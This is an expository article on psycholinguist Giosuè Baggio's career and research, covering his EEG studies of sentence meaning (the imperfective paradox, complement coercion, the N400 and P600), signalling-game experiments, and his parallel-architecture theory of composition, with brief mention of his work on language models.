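# Giosuè Baggio's career and research, from meaning in the brain to language models

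## Baggio's training, posts and main publications

Giosuè Baggio is an Italian cognitive scientist and professor of psycholinguistics, the study of how people learn, produce and understand language, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. He mainly studies how a reader's brain retrieves the meanings of words and combines them into the meaning of a sentence. Since 2024 he has also written about language models, including whether they refer to things or understand the text they produce. In his university profile, *Giosuè Baggio*, he asks how brains and computers each represent and process linguistic meaning. As an internalist about meaning, he holds that an explanation of meaning must describe structures in the speaker's mind and brain. His conclusions about machines therefore depend a good deal on what he thinks brain research has found in people.

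A language model is a neural network (a program loosely based on networks of nerve cells) trained to predict text. It generates text by computing which words are likely to follow the words so far, picking one, and repeating.

Baggio's own evidence comes largely from electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp record the small voltage changes that large groups of neurons produce, millisecond by millisecond. Unrelated brain activity obscures the response to any single word, so researchers present many words of the same kind and average the recordings. The average response to an event such as a word is called an event-related potential (ERP). The N400 is a negative deflection in the ERP that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word and is larger when the word fits its context poorly. In *Finding Language in the Brain*, an article for general readers, Baggio gives the example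 "I want that beautiful democracy in our garden". The sentence is grammatical, but gardens don't contain democracies, so "democracy" should produce a larger N400 than "tree" would in the same place.

With "tree" put back, the sentence also illustrates compositionality, the principle that the meanings of a phrase's parts and the way they combine determine the phrase's meaning. A reader knows from how the words are combined that the tree is beautiful and the garden is ours, not the reverse. Words like "flat" complicate the principle, because "flat" means different things when it describes a tyre, beer or a musical note. In most of his work, Baggio studies how closely the brain follows this principle.

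### Amsterdam and Nijmegen

Baggio studied philosophy at the universities of Pavia and Strasbourg, then took an MSc at the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) in Amsterdam, where the logician Michiel van Lambalgen taught him. In 2003 he asked the neuroscientist Peter Hagoort for an internship at the Donders Centre for Cognitive Neuroimaging in Nijmegen. In *Reasoning and the brain*, a short memoir for a volume honouring van Lambalgen, Hagoort recalls a "young, brilliant student" with a solid training in philosophy and logic who wanted to apply it to the neural basis of meaning.

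The internship contributed to Baggio's master's thesis. ILLC's *25 May 2004, Master of Logic defense, Giosuè Baggio* (2004) lists van Lambalgen as supervisor and Hagoort as co-supervisor, who both later supervised his doctorate. In *Two ERP studies on Dutch temporal semantics*, Baggio (2004) begins by complaining that psycholinguists had always cared about meaning but had rarely used formal semantics, the logical study of meaning, to interpret their data. One of his two experiments used Dutch sentences in which the tense of the verb clashed with a time adverb, roughly as "yesterday" clashes with "will arrive". The clash produced a P600, a late positive deflection that researchers usually associate with grammatical difficulty, but Baggio interpreted it as a sign of semantic processing.

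The two supervisors wanted different things from the collaboration. Hagoort had the recording methods and a research group, and wanted a firmer formal basis for experiments on language. Van Lambalgen had recently spent a sabbatical in Edinburgh with Keith Stenning, studying the psychology of reasoning. He had also worked with Fritz Hamm on a formal theory of tense and aspect (whether a verb presents an event as under way or finished), which appeared as *The Proper Treatment of Events* in 2005.

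That theory treats understanding a sentence about time as a kind of defeasible inference. In deductive logic a valid conclusion stays valid whatever else one learns: extra premises cannot undo it. Everyday conclusions are not like that. Hagoort's illustration is a man who was building a barn when a neighbour came by for a chat. The reader assumes that the barn got finished, although nobody has said so. If lightning strikes the man instead, the reader gives the assumption up. On van Lambalgen and Hamm's account, the reader first computes a minimal model, the simplest situation that fits what the text has said so far, and recomputes it when new information rules that situation out. (Psycholinguists call such a mental representation of the situation a discourse model.)

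The doctoral project tested whether the brain goes through the same steps as a logical theory of this kind. The theory itself does not refer to neurons or require the brain to work this way. If readers recompute a model when the lightning strikes, their brain signals at that point should differ from those in the version with the neighbour. Hagoort, van Lambalgen and two colleagues proposed this idea to NWO, the Dutch research council, in "Reasoning and the Brain", which included plans to record both the electrical and the magnetic activity of the brain. The grant funded two doctoral positions. Baggio took one, and Judith Pijnacker took the other, on defeasible inference in people with autism.

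The project led to Baggio's (2009) thesis for Radboud University Nijmegen, *Semantics and the electrophysiology of meaning: Tense, aspect, event structure*. Its central experiment had already appeared in a journal article (Baggio, 2008), in which he and both supervisors used ERPs to test a processing hypothesis that he and van Lambalgen had derived from the formal theory the year before. According to Hagoort, the project's results agreed with the model's predictions, and it yielded seven publications co-authored with van Lambalgen besides the two theses. Hagoort was a supervisor and co-author writing in a tribute, so this is a friendly summary. At the doctoral ceremony, he praised Baggio's modesty but called the ambition to develop a neurobiology of meaning "far from modest".

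### Trieste and the signalling games

Baggio stayed in Nijmegen as a postdoctoral fellow at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics. In 2011 he and Hagoort published an account of the N400 as a balance between retrieving word meanings from memory and unifying them into a whole. He then moved to the International School for Advanced Studies (SISSA) in Trieste. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Peter Hagoort* (2025), a list of Hagoort's doctoral students, lists his position there as research fellow in cognitive neuroscience, while CoLing Lab's *[Seminar] Prof. Giosuè Baggio* (2022), the notice for a talk he gave in Pisa, gives it as assistant professor.

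In Trieste he turned to the related question of where the structure in a language comes from. He studied it using the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis devised. A sender sees a state of affairs that the receiver cannot see, and sends a signal. The receiver then guesses the state. The signals have no meaning at first, so the players have to settle on a code as they play.

Moreno and Baggio (2015), in *Role Asymmetry and Code Transmission in Signaling Games*, examined which player adjusts to the other. Players who swapped roles every round shared the adjusting. When roles stayed fixed, receivers changed their mappings more often, while senders kept their original code, which became the common one. Computer simulations reproduced the pattern from the single assumption that the player who receives in the first round is more likely than the partner to adjust. Transmission therefore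 has a direction even in a two-person game, much as it does from teacher to pupil.

Baggio and his colleagues then chained the games together, so that the receiver in one game became the sender in the next and a newcomer became the receiver. Iga Nowak and Baggio used such chains in 2016 to study how word order and morphology (the internal structure of words) emerge in compositional languages. Massimo Lumaca and Baggio used them to study melody in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution of Melodic Structures in Multi-generational Signaling Games* (2017), which lists Baggio's affiliations as SISSA and NTNU.

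*Music Evolution in the Laboratory* (Lumaca, Ravignani and Baggio, 2018) describes the melody experiment. Each chain ran for eight generations. On every trial, the sender saw a face expressing one of five emotions and composed a riff of five equally long notes on a computer keyboard. The receiver heard the riff over headphones and picked one of the five faces. Both players then saw the original face and the receiver's choice. When receivers became senders, they had to pass on the code they had learned, and their memory errors altered it slightly each time. The riffs changed in a consistent direction over the generations, with successive notes moving closer together in pitch, contours becoming smoother and more symmetrical, and short motifs recurring. Small steps in pitch are also common in the melodies of many musical traditions, including those of indigenous North America, Europe and Asia.

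Lumaca and colleagues favour the explanation that a code has to pass through each learner's memory. Patterns that are easy to process and recall are passed on more often, so a bias too weak to notice in one person adds up along the chain. No player needs to intend the resulting structure. They acknowledge that no one has yet shown that the mechanisms at work in a chain of eight volunteers also operated over centuries of real music. They also point out that the evidence up to then was almost all behavioural, although the hypothesis concerns the brain.

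Lumaca and Baggio had begun to fill that second gap in 2016 with an ERP study of how people learn, transmit and modify an artificial code. *Functional connectivity in human auditory networks* (Lumaca, Kleber, Brattico and colleagues, 2019) controlled the starting material much more tightly. Each participant played two games with a confederate, first as receiver for 70 trials and then as sender for 30, and was told to pass the code on as faithfully as possible. The five melodies differed in how unpredictable their contours were: one was a monotone with an entropy of 0 bits, two had 0.81 bits, and two had 1 bit. Because everyone started from comparable material, the researchers could look for the sources of differences in transmission in the individual participants, particularly in the connections within their auditory networks. Baggio has continued this line of work, co-authoring papers on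 brain networks and musical abilities as recently as 2026.

### Trondheim

Baggio joined NTNU in 2014. Of his research there, the work closest to his training in logic is on quantifiers, words such as "every", "some" and "most". A person can check whether every dot on a screen is blue by going through the dots one by one and stopping at the first that is not, without counting. To check whether most of the dots are blue, the person has to compare the number that are blue with the number that are not. Logicians describe this as a difference in computational complexity. A machine with a fixed number of internal states and no further memory can do the "every" task for any number of dots, but not the "most" task.

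The distinction is mathematical, and it is an open question whether brain activity reflects it. Baggio investigated this experimentally with Heming Strømholt Bremnes and Jakub Szymanik. Their 2022 article, *Computational complexity explains neural differences in quantifier verification*, reports evidence that it does, and a 2024 sequel added memory load as a second factor. Baggio also lists a short book with Bremnes, *Processing Logical Meaning*, as forthcoming from Cambridge University Press.

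Baggio co-directs the university's Language Acquisition and Language Processing Lab, which NTNU describes as led by Mila Vulchanova, a specialist in language development. NTNU's page *Language Acquisition and Language Processing Lab* dates the lab to 2005, when it started with a single early eye-tracker, and calls it the oldest experimental language lab in Norway. It now has equipment for EEG, eye and motion tracking, optical brain imaging and social robotics. The lab mainly studies semantics, including how meaning relates to grammar, logic and perception, but its projects range from the language of small children in a digital age to spatial communication in old age. One project, from 2020 to 2024, aimed to model the N400 with a simulated neural network. In autumn 2026 Baggio was also coordinating teaching and supervision in English linguistics at his department and serving a 2025–2029 term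 as an elected staff representative on the humanities faculty's board.

### The books and the turn to language models

Baggio has published two books, both during his years in Trondheim. *Meaning in the Brain* (2018) is a theoretical monograph on how the brain constructs meaning. *Neurolinguistics* (2022), part of the MIT Press Essential Knowledge series, introduces the study of language in the brain to readers without specialist training. It begins with the history of the field, then covers when and where the brain processes language, models of that processing, the growth of language networks in children, bilingualism, literacy and language disorders. Arabic and Spanish translations came out in 2025.

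The article with the garden sentence draws on both books and sets out a view of computation that helps in reading his later work on machines. Baggio argues that a calculus, a system of rules for combining abstract units, is probably the best available model of language in the brain. He credits Noam Chomsky with building such systems for syntax and Richard Montague with doing so for meaning. But he does not think that the brain runs language as a laptop runs a program. A text file looks the same when opened, whatever else is on the screen, whereas the meaning of "tree" that a reader retrieves depends on whether the context is an artificial Christmas tree or a rare olive. He also warns against confusing a simulation with the thing simulated. Climate scientists can simulate a heat wave on a computer without concluding that a heat wave is a computation, but he thinks people who study the mind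 find that distinction much harder to maintain.

In 2024, Baggio and Elliot Murphy wrote his first paper on meaning in language models, which disputes an argument that such models can refer. According to Baggio, *Computational Linguistics* published it in 2026. In 2025, he and three colleagues published two experimental studies of how models interpret Norwegian sentences of the type "she began the book", where the reader has to supply the missing activity. *Nature* published his essay on whether machine learning could help unify theories of cognition the same year. A forthcoming article in the philosophy journal *Think* compares the output of generative AI to sleep-talking.

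## Brain recordings of how people build sentence meaning

### The imperfective paradox

Readers who learn that a girl was writing a letter usually assume that she finished it, but the sentence does not entail this. Linguists call this puzzle the imperfective paradox, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* lists it among the most important observations about aspect. It looks paradoxical because "writing a letter" means writing meant to produce a complete letter, yet a speaker can say without contradiction that no complete letter ever existed.

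"Writing letters" does not raise the puzzle because the phrase doesn't specify how many letters, so the writing has no built-in end point. Readers therefore tend to conclude that the girl wrote at least one letter, whatever happened next. Linguists call such phrases activities, and they call phrases with a built-in end point accomplishments.

Baggio and van Lambalgen analysed the paradox in *The processing consequences of the imperfective paradox* (2007), using the event calculus, the planning formalism on which van Lambalgen and Hamm had built their theory of tense. A planner cannot list everything that might go wrong, so in the formalism, an activity continues until something stops it. In the sentence "The girl was writing a letter when her friend spilled coffee on the paper", the spill stops the writing.

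After the first clause, the reader builds a minimal model. The reader assumes that anything the text mentions but gives no reason to believe, such as the "if" part of a conditional, is false, and leaves out whatever neither the text nor background knowledge brings in. The text has mentioned no obstacle, so the reader assumes that there is none. Writing continues unless something stops it, and a letter is finite, so the writing must eventually produce a complete letter, which the reader adds to the model.

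The reader then learns that the friend spilled coffee on the paper while the girl was still writing. Knowing that this would stop her from writing, the reader has to recompute the model without the complete letter. If the coffee had landed on the tablecloth, the reader could have added the accident to the model and kept the complete letter.

To predict when these steps would show up in brain signals, Baggio and van Lambalgen added the psycholinguistic principle of immediacy, which holds that readers interpret each word as they read it.

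### The coffee experiment

In *Computing and recomputing discourse models*, Baggio, van Lambalgen and Hagoort (2008) tested those predictions on Dutch students. They recorded 31 students and excluded seven who had too many contaminated recordings, leaving 24. Each sentence appeared one word every 600 milliseconds. Participants then chose between two statements, for example that the girl had written a letter or that she had written none. The four conditions paired each of the two kinds of phrase with each of the two places where the coffee was spilled.

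| The girl was writing | Coffee lands on | Predicted change to the model | Average "no letter" answers, out of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| letters | the tablecloth | extension | 4.1 |
| letters | the paper | extension | 5.8 |
| a letter | the tablecloth | extension | 9.6 |
| a letter | the paper | recomputation | 18.1 |

In a Dutch "when" clause, the verb comes last, so participants read the equivalent of "when her friend coffee on the paper spilled". They could not know what had happened to the paper until the final word, which was the same in all four conditions.

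At the noun, "tablecloth" produced a larger N400 than "paper", as expected for a word less related to writing. At the verb, the N400 did not differ, but when the girl was writing a single letter, the verb produced a more negative signal after "paper" than after "tablecloth". This difference lasted from about 400 to 800 milliseconds and appeared mostly over the front of the head, more on the left. ERP researchers call this a sustained anterior negativity. The sentences about "letters" showed no such difference.

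Participants who more often answered that there was no letter also tended to show a larger effect. The correlation was −0.415 (p = 0.043), and it is negative because a larger effect means a lower voltage. It accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation among 24 people, which is modest support for a link between the brain response and the withdrawn inference.

The participants' answers were less clear-cut than the theory. Even with coffee on the paper, they chose "no letter" on fewer than half the trials, and they differed widely from one another. The average brain response therefore probably mixes trials on which readers concluded there was no letter with trials on which they did not. Baggio and colleagues also tested the "letter" and "letters" sentences separately. They found an effect in one pair and none in the other, but did not report a direct test of whether the effect differed between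 the pairs.

Baggio and colleagues discuss several other explanations. According to one, from possible-worlds semantics, a reader might expect the course of events in which the girl finishes and be surprised when events take another course. They reply that surprise requires an earlier expectation, and that lowering this expectation is also a kind of recomputation, of probabilities instead of models. They concede that their data do not uniquely support their own theory.

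Readers might instead leave the fate of the letter open until the end of the sentence. Baggio and colleagues argue against this because the tablecloth clause gives no evidence that the girl finished. Readers who had been waiting for evidence would still have none, yet participants mostly answered that she had finished. This is a good argument about the answers, but it is weaker for ordinary reading because every sentence came with a question about its outcome. The researchers accept that the task may have prompted inferences that readers would not otherwise make.

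The result is compatible with strict compositionality, the view that a sentence's parts and their arrangement determine its meaning, because it bears more on how readers reach that meaning than on what the meaning is. But if the recomputation account is right, readers do not simply add the meaning of each new clause to their earlier interpretation. They must also discard part of that interpretation, and they need to know something about coffee and paper to decide which part.

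### Complement coercion

Sentences such as "The journalist began the article" challenge strict compositionality more directly. People begin activities, and an article is a thing, so readers take the sentence to mean that the journalist began writing the article, although no word in it means "writing". Linguists call this complement coercion.

In *Coercion and Compositionality* (2010), Baggio, Choma and colleagues again used the event calculus, this time to represent "begin" with the clause *Initiates(start, a, t)*, in which a starting event sets off an activity *a* at time *t*. Finding a value for *a* is an example of what they call unification. In "began the meeting", the noun supplies the value because a meeting is an event. In "began the article", the reader has to infer an activity from what journalists usually do with articles. Earlier experiments had found that people read the second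 kind of sentence more slowly than the first, so the verb "begin" cannot be the only cause of the difficulty.

The researchers recorded 21 native speakers of English and analysed the data from 18. Participants read 53 sentences in each of three versions, in which, for example, the journalist "wrote", "began" or "astonished" the article. They did not have to judge each sentence and were told only that there would be some questions at the end, so the objection about the task in the coffee experiment is much weaker here.

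Both "began" and "astonished" led to a larger N400 at "article" than "wrote" did, and the two effects did not differ between 300 and 550 milliseconds. The response to the anomaly ("astonished") then faded, but the response to coercion ("began") lasted until the end of the recorded second and was reliably more negative from 700 milliseconds on. By then the next word had already appeared, so Baggio and colleagues allow that the long negativity may be two N400s in a row, one for "article" and one for the word after it.

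Baggio and colleagues conclude that the finding seems to challenge strongly compositional theories, because the reader's interpretation includes more than the word meanings and syntax provide. A compositionalist can answer that the syntax contains an unpronounced verb, which supplies the missing part of "began the article". Baggio and colleagues object that this theory requires extra operations in both syntax and semantics, and that hidden syntax should produce a P600 instead of a negativity. The second objection is shaky, since Baggio had interpreted a P600 as semantic in his master's thesis. If either syntactic or semantic processing can produce a P600, its absence cannot rule out hidden syntax.

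*The Processing Consequences of Compositionality*, by Baggio, van Lambalgen and Hagoort, opens by noting that many people consider the principle of compositionality formally vacuous. With enough freedom to choose the parts and their meanings, a theorist can make almost any language compositional. An experiment can therefore only provide evidence against a version of the principle that limits this freedom, for instance by ruling out silent verbs.

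Kuperberg and colleagues, in *Electrophysiological correlates of complement coercion* (2010), found an early response similar to Baggio's, but their late response was a positivity rather than his long negativity. They suggested that the positivity reflected delayed attempts to retrieve the event that the noun implied. The two groups agree that coercion requires extra processing.

De Almeida (2011), in *We don't coerce*, rejects the usual interpretation of longer reading times, arguing that they do not show that readers extract an activity from the dictionary entry for "book". This objection applies less to Baggio's account than to some others, because his account lets general knowledge supply the activity. But brain recordings have the same limitation, because a larger response to "began the article" shows that something took more work, not what the work was.

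### Retrieval, unification and the N400

How much these results show about combining meanings depends on what the N400 measures. The 1980 experiment by Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard that first described the N400 included the sentence "The officer shot the man with a moon". Nothing in the context prepares the reader for "moon", so its meaning may be harder to retrieve from memory. It is also harder to fit into the sentence once retrieved. Either difficulty could make the N400 larger, and the same contexts tend to cause both.

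In *The balance between memory and unification in semantics*, Baggio and Hagoort distinguish a memory store for words, a unification buffer that combines words into new structures, and a control system. In their account, memory and unification interact at each word until they reach a balance, and this interaction produces the N400. A large N400 therefore need not mean that a word is hard to retrieve or that it is hard to combine. Hagoort's group has since looked for the brain areas involved. In *Semantic unification modulates N400 and BOLD signal change in the brain*, Zhu, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2019) combined EEG with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, partly because it was unclear whether activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which earlier studies had linked to unification, was specific to unification.

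Brouwer and colleagues defend a simpler account in *A Neurocomputational Model of the N400 and the P600 in Language Processing* (2016), in which the N400 reflects only the retrieval of a word's meaning and the P600 reflects its integration into the interpretation of the sentence. Their main motivation comes from semantic illusions, such as "the javelin threw the athletes". These sentences are grammatical but absurd, yet they can produce a P600 without a larger N400. If the N400 measured how hard it is to combine meanings, it should be larger for these sentences. On the retrieval account, it isn't larger because javelins and athletes go together, which makes each word easy to retrieve.

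The coercion experiment provides some evidence against this view. Baggio and colleagues asked people to complete "The journalist began the ___" and "The journalist wrote the ___". The nouns later used in the experiment came up about equally often, at 6 and 9 per cent on average. The researchers argue that if readers expected the nouns equally, easier retrieval cannot explain the smaller N400 after "wrote". However, a word that people rarely give as a completion can still be easier to retrieve after a related verb, and "wrote" is more closely related to "article" than "began" is. Completion rates this low are an insensitive test of that effect. If retrieval does explain the N400 in this experiment, only the later negativity would remain as evidence for the extra step of finding an activity.

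The coffee experiment is harder to fit into the retrieval account. A reader who stops assuming that the letter was finished is surely revising an interpretation, so Brouwer's scheme would predict a P600, but Baggio and colleagues recorded a negativity. This suggests that the N400 and P600 are not enough to account for interpretation, though it does not establish Baggio and colleagues' own account of the N400, which did not change at the verb either.

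### Two-word phrases

Understanding a whole sentence involves many processes at once, so researchers have tried to study how words combine in the smallest phrases where this happens. Much of this work uses magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. Pylkkänen (2019) reviewed the results in *The neural basis of combinatory syntax and semantics* and described a rapid peak of activity in the left anterior temporal lobe, followed by activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. She argued that both regions compute meaning rather than syntactic structure.

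Baggio used ERPs to study the same question. In a 2020 study with Fritz, he reported distinct effects of denotation (what a phrase picks out) and intensionality, which sets adjectives like "fake" apart from adjectives like "red". A fake gun is not a gun, so a reader cannot interpret "fake gun" by looking for guns that are also fake, as they could with "red gun". Olstad, Fritz and Baggio (2020) compared nouns in modification, as in "red boat", with nouns in predication, as in "the boat is red", and concluded that distinct neural mechanisms support the two. If so, "composition" may cover several operations, and a search for one brain signature of it could fail for that reason alone.

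In such experiments, researchers measure the response to a phrase, subtract the response to a baseline meant to involve no composition, and attribute the difference to composition. This only works if people do not compose in the baseline. *Flexible Composition* (Bemis and Pylkkänen, 2013) showed that they can, depending on the task. When participants checked each word separately against a patch of colour and an outline, "red cup" produced combinatorial activity in the left anterior temporal lobe at 200 to 250 milliseconds, but "cup red" did not. When the task showed a single coloured shape instead, "cup red" also produced such activity.

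In *How (not) to look for meaning composition in the brain*, Călinescu, Ramchand and Baggio (2023) centre their critique of the whole field on experimental design. A good experiment would compare two conditions that differ only in whether readers compose meanings, but they argue that no current design does this.

Scrambled sentences are one example, because readers may still combine the words. In an fMRI experiment, Mollica and colleagues swapped words in a sentence up to seven times, and brain activity stayed about as high as for the intact version. It dropped only when the scrambling put related words too far apart for readers to connect them. Readers can also find some meaning in nonsense sentences such as "The tevill will sawl a pand", where they can work out that one thing will do something to another. They are less likely to combine words by accident in a list without grammatical words,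 but such a list differs from a sentence in too many other ways.

Călinescu and colleagues rate two-word phrases as a medium problem on three criteria: how closely the conditions match, the risk of accidental composition, and naturalness. They rate no design as a low problem overall. They also exclude classic anomalies as a way to isolate composition, because the brain may still try to make sense of an anomalous sentence. That objection applies to the "astonished the article" sentence from 2010, although the comparison is still useful for its original purpose of setting coercion beside a standard N400 effect. Their criticism concerns only the search for composition, and they stress that the same designs may suit other questions.

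Some of the difficulty may lie in linguistic theory, and Călinescu and colleagues suggest that linguists might have to rethink the assumption that each step in building syntax has a matching step in building meaning. In 2025 the three returned to nouns in predication and modification, measuring the N400 and the brain's alpha and beta rhythms (roughly 8 to 12 and 13 to 30 cycles per second). They concluded that word meaning outweighs syntax when readers combine nouns with their context. But in another ERP study that year, Afoian, Vulchanova and Baggio used evidence from grammatical agreement to argue that grammar constrains composition. How much readers rely on syntax may vary with the construction, and neither result supports a general rule.

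### Beyond the scalp: a study of patients

Scalp recordings have limits that better baselines would not remove. Many different arrangements of active neurons can produce the same pattern of voltages on the scalp, so EEG alone cannot establish where in the brain a response arises. A waveform also does not show which mental operation produced it. Other researchers had recorded sustained anterior negativities when a phrase like "the girl" could refer to either of two girls, and when a sentence beginning with "before" told events in reverse order. Baggio and colleagues accepted in 2008 that the effect is probably not specific to language and may reflect demands on working memory. Finally, a response can accompany an interpretation without being necessary for reaching it.

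Patients can provide another kind of evidence, because an illness may disrupt one part of interpretation and spare the rest. In *Formal Semantics in the Neurology Clinic*, Baggio, Granello and colleagues (2016) studied amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a degenerative disease of the motor system that also affects thinking or behaviour in a quarter to a half of patients. They tested aspectual coercion, in which a time phrase changes the kind of event that a verb phrase describes. "She wrote the letter in two hours" implies that she finished, but if the sentence ends with "for two hours" instead, the reader has to drop the assumption that the letter was completed, much as in the coffee experiment.

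Thirteen Italian patients and 13 healthy people of similar age and education judged whether each of 144 phrases described a possible event. Some phrases needed no coercion, such as "repairing the television in half an hour". Others required the reader to add something, such as failed attempts in "switching on the television in half an hour". Others required the reader to delete something, as in "repairing the television for half an hour", or to both add and delete.

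The researchers had three hypotheses. If patients had lost the event structures, they would answer at random throughout. If the disease had damaged the coercion operations, patients would reject the phrases that need them and accept the rest. If it had damaged the constraints on coercion, patients would be too willing to accept odd combinations.

The patients did accept more of them. Of the 16 phrases where the reader had to delete something, patients accepted 13.5 on average and controls 9.8. Of the 16 where the reader had to add something, patients accepted 11.5 and controls 7.8. Baggio and colleagues see this as a deficit in the constraints. But the patients also accepted more of the phrases that needed no coercion, 14.1 against 11.6, so they may simply have been readier to agree. The overall analysis showed no sign that the gap between the groups depended on the type of coercion.

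After the researchers subtracted each person's score on the ordinary phrases, the groups still differed only on the deletion cases (p = 0.027). This result is tentative because the study compared three types of coercion and had 13 people in each group. The scores count against the first two hypotheses, since the patients neither answered at random nor rejected the phrases that needed coercion. They are much weaker evidence that ALS damages a specific set of constraints.

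## Theory and computer models of meaning and grammar

### Meaning as something the brain builds

In the coffee experiment, readers seemed to keep revising an interpretation as new words came in. In *Meaning in the Brain*, Baggio (2018) proposes a general theory of how the brain arrives at such interpretations. On his theory, the brain constructs meaning internally and does not derive it from the input. He argues that readers have the illusion that meaning arrives with the words because the brain's systems for perception, meaning and grammar work too fast for people to notice them.

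Baggio argues that the brain has three semantic systems, relational, interpretive and evolutionary, and he develops a neural theory of each. He draws on three kinds of formal work that roughly match them. Vector-space semantics represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words that appear in similar texts, such as "letter" and "paper", have similar lists. This representation suits a system for relations among stored meanings. Discourse representation theory describes how a listener keeps track of the people and things a text has introduced, as an interpretive system would have to. The signalling games from Baggio's years in Trieste show how people come to share a code.

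One objection to the claim that meaning does not come from the input is that the input determines much of how a sentence is interpreted. "The dog bit the postman" and "The postman bit the dog" contain the same words, and readers can tell who was hurt only from their order. Baggio can accept this, because word order can guide the brain as it constructs a meaning without itself being a meaning. But he then needs to explain how much of an interpretation comes from grammar and how much from what the reader already knows about dogs and postmen.

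### Two routes to an interpretation

Linguists have often argued for compositionality on the grounds that people understand sentences they have never met before, and so must work out the meaning from the parts and the syntax. But a procedure that also used context or general knowledge would explain the same fact. Baggio and colleagues questioned this argument in their chapter on the processing consequences of compositionality. Baggio later concluded, in *Compositionality in a parallel architecture for language processing* (2021), that none of the classic arguments establishes compositionality as a property of human language.

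He instead makes the more modest argument that competent speakers can give most expressions in their language at least one meaning that depends only on the parts and the syntax. This requires that people be able to compute the compositional meaning, but allows them to settle on a different one. For example, a speaker can work out that "my surgeon is a butcher" might describe someone with two jobs, but will usually hear it as a complaint.

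In *Composition and compositionality in a parallel architecture for language processing* (2022), Baggio describes one processing stream that follows the syntax and another, "asyntactic" stream that combines word meanings without it. The two can produce an interpretation jointly or independently, and compositionality constrains only the stream that follows the syntax. Baggio and colleagues had already referred to an independent level of semantic combination in their 2010 paper on coercion.

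The term "parallel architecture" comes from the linguist Ray Jackendoff. In his theory, sound, syntax and meaning each have their own rules for building structures, and further rules link these structures. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition usually assume that syntax alone builds structure and that the other components interpret the result. In *The Present and Future of Parallel Architectures of Language and Cognition* (2025), Baggio, Cohn and Wittenberg treat parallelism as a general hypothesis about how the many kinds of representation involved in language fit together.

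The best-known evidence for an independent semantic stream comes from a 2005 ERP experiment by Albert Kim and Lee Osterhout, which used sentences beginning "The hearty meal was devouring ...". When the reader reaches the verb, the syntax-driven stream treats the meal as the eater, because "was devouring" is active. The asyntactic stream uses only the meanings of "hearty", "meal" and "devour", so it treats the meal as the thing eaten, because people devour meals.

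In the asyntactic stream, "devouring" fits well after "meal", so the N400 should not increase. The syntax-driven stream also runs smoothly, because the sentence is grammatical. A conflict arises only when the reader compares the two results, which give the meal incompatible roles, and Baggio attributes the P600 to this conflict. Kim and Osterhout did record a P600, and Kim and Sikos replicated it in 2011.

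The account makes a different prediction for "The dusty tabletop was devouring ...". Tabletops don't eat and aren't eaten, so the asyntactic stream finds no plausible role for the noun, and the verb is a poor fit but causes no conflict.

| Sentence | Role from syntax | Role from word meanings | ERP effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hearty meal was devoured | eaten | eaten | none (comparison sentence) |
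| The hearty meal was devouring | eater | eaten | P600 |
| The dusty tabletop was devouring | eater | neither | N400 |

This pattern supports the two-stream account, but other accounts can explain much of it. Some critics think readers are reacting to a simple violation, because "devour" needs a subject that can act and a meal cannot. They point out that if an attractive alternative caused the P600, it should depend on how well the noun would have suited the other role, and in most of the relevant studies it did not. The tabletop sentence is harder for these critics to explain, because a tabletop cannot act either, but the sentence produced an N400.

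*A Neurocomputational Model of the N400 and the P600 in Language Processing* gives a single-stream account. On this account, "meal" makes "devouring" easy to retrieve, so the N400 stays small, but the resulting meaning is absurd and hard to integrate, so the P600 grows. The tabletop sentence should produce a large P600 as well as a large N400, because its meaning is just as absurd. Defenders of the account can reply that a large N400 could hide the P600 that follows it, because the two have opposite signs and overlap in time. That is possible, but it makes the account harder to test with scalp recordings.

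*Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) presents a third account, which divides processing by depth instead of by type of information. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the word's probability given the text before it, so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. The model splits surprisal into the sum of two parts. The surprise that remains on a quick, shallow interpretation corresponds to the N400, and the discrepancy between that interpretation and a deeper one corresponds to the P600. A reader who skims "The hearty meal was devouring" may take it for "The hearty meal was devoured", so the shallow surprise is small and the discrepancy is large. The tabletop sentence doesn't closely resemble any plausible sentence, so most of its surprisal falls in the shallow part. In simulations, the model reproduced both of Kim and Osterhout's effects.

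The model also deals with a result that role conflict alone does not explain. "James unlocked the gardener" produces only an N400 after a brief context, but an N400 followed by a P600 after a longer passage. The words are the same, so any conflict between their meanings and the syntax should be too. A two-stream theory would also need to explain how the wider context affects the comparison.

### From streams to programs

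Michalon and Baggio (2019), in *Meaning-driven syntactic predictions in a parallel processing architecture*, turned the conflict account into a working algorithm. One part predicts from word meanings whether a noun should be the subject or the object of the verb. They built two versions of this part, one using probabilities and the other a neural network. Another part, a dependency parser, links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link. For the meal sentence, the meaning-based part should predict "object" while the parser outputs "subject". The program compares the labels and registers a conflict if they differ.

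Michalon and Baggio ran the system on Kim and Osterhout's sentences and report that it classified them with adequate accuracy and detected the conflicts as intended. The result shows that word meanings contain enough information to predict a noun's role, and that a simple comparison can pick out the sentences that produce a P600. But the program outputs a pair of labels rather than a voltage, so it does not predict the size or onset of the P600. Michalon and Baggio also designed the two parts to work independently, so the system's success cannot show that the brain keeps meaning and grammar apart.

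A better test would compare this design with a network that handles everything together. Michalon and Baggio take up that comparison in *Parallel by design?* (2026). A single-stream network processes the words' meanings and arrangement in the same layers, so the two kinds of information can mix from the start. A dual-stream network processes them on separate paths that meet later. If both networks learned a task equally well, the separation would be unnecessary for that task, though the brain might still use it. If only the dual-stream network also made human-like errors or matched human ERPs, that would be better evidence for Baggio's theory than accuracy alone.

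In a 2024 keynote lecture, Baggio said that each stream generates its own intermediate representations and that both contribute at the same time to a discourse model, which the reader updates with every word. Because the streams work independently, they can be redundant, as in "The hearty meal was devoured", where either would give the right answer. They can also conflict, as in "The hearty meal was devouring", and in other sentences one may dominate. Baggio also presented a computational model that, by his account, agrees with the experimental results and demonstrates the importance of the intermediate representations. The conflict account of the P600 depends on comparing the streams' separate results, which a network that mixed the two kinds of information immediately would not have.

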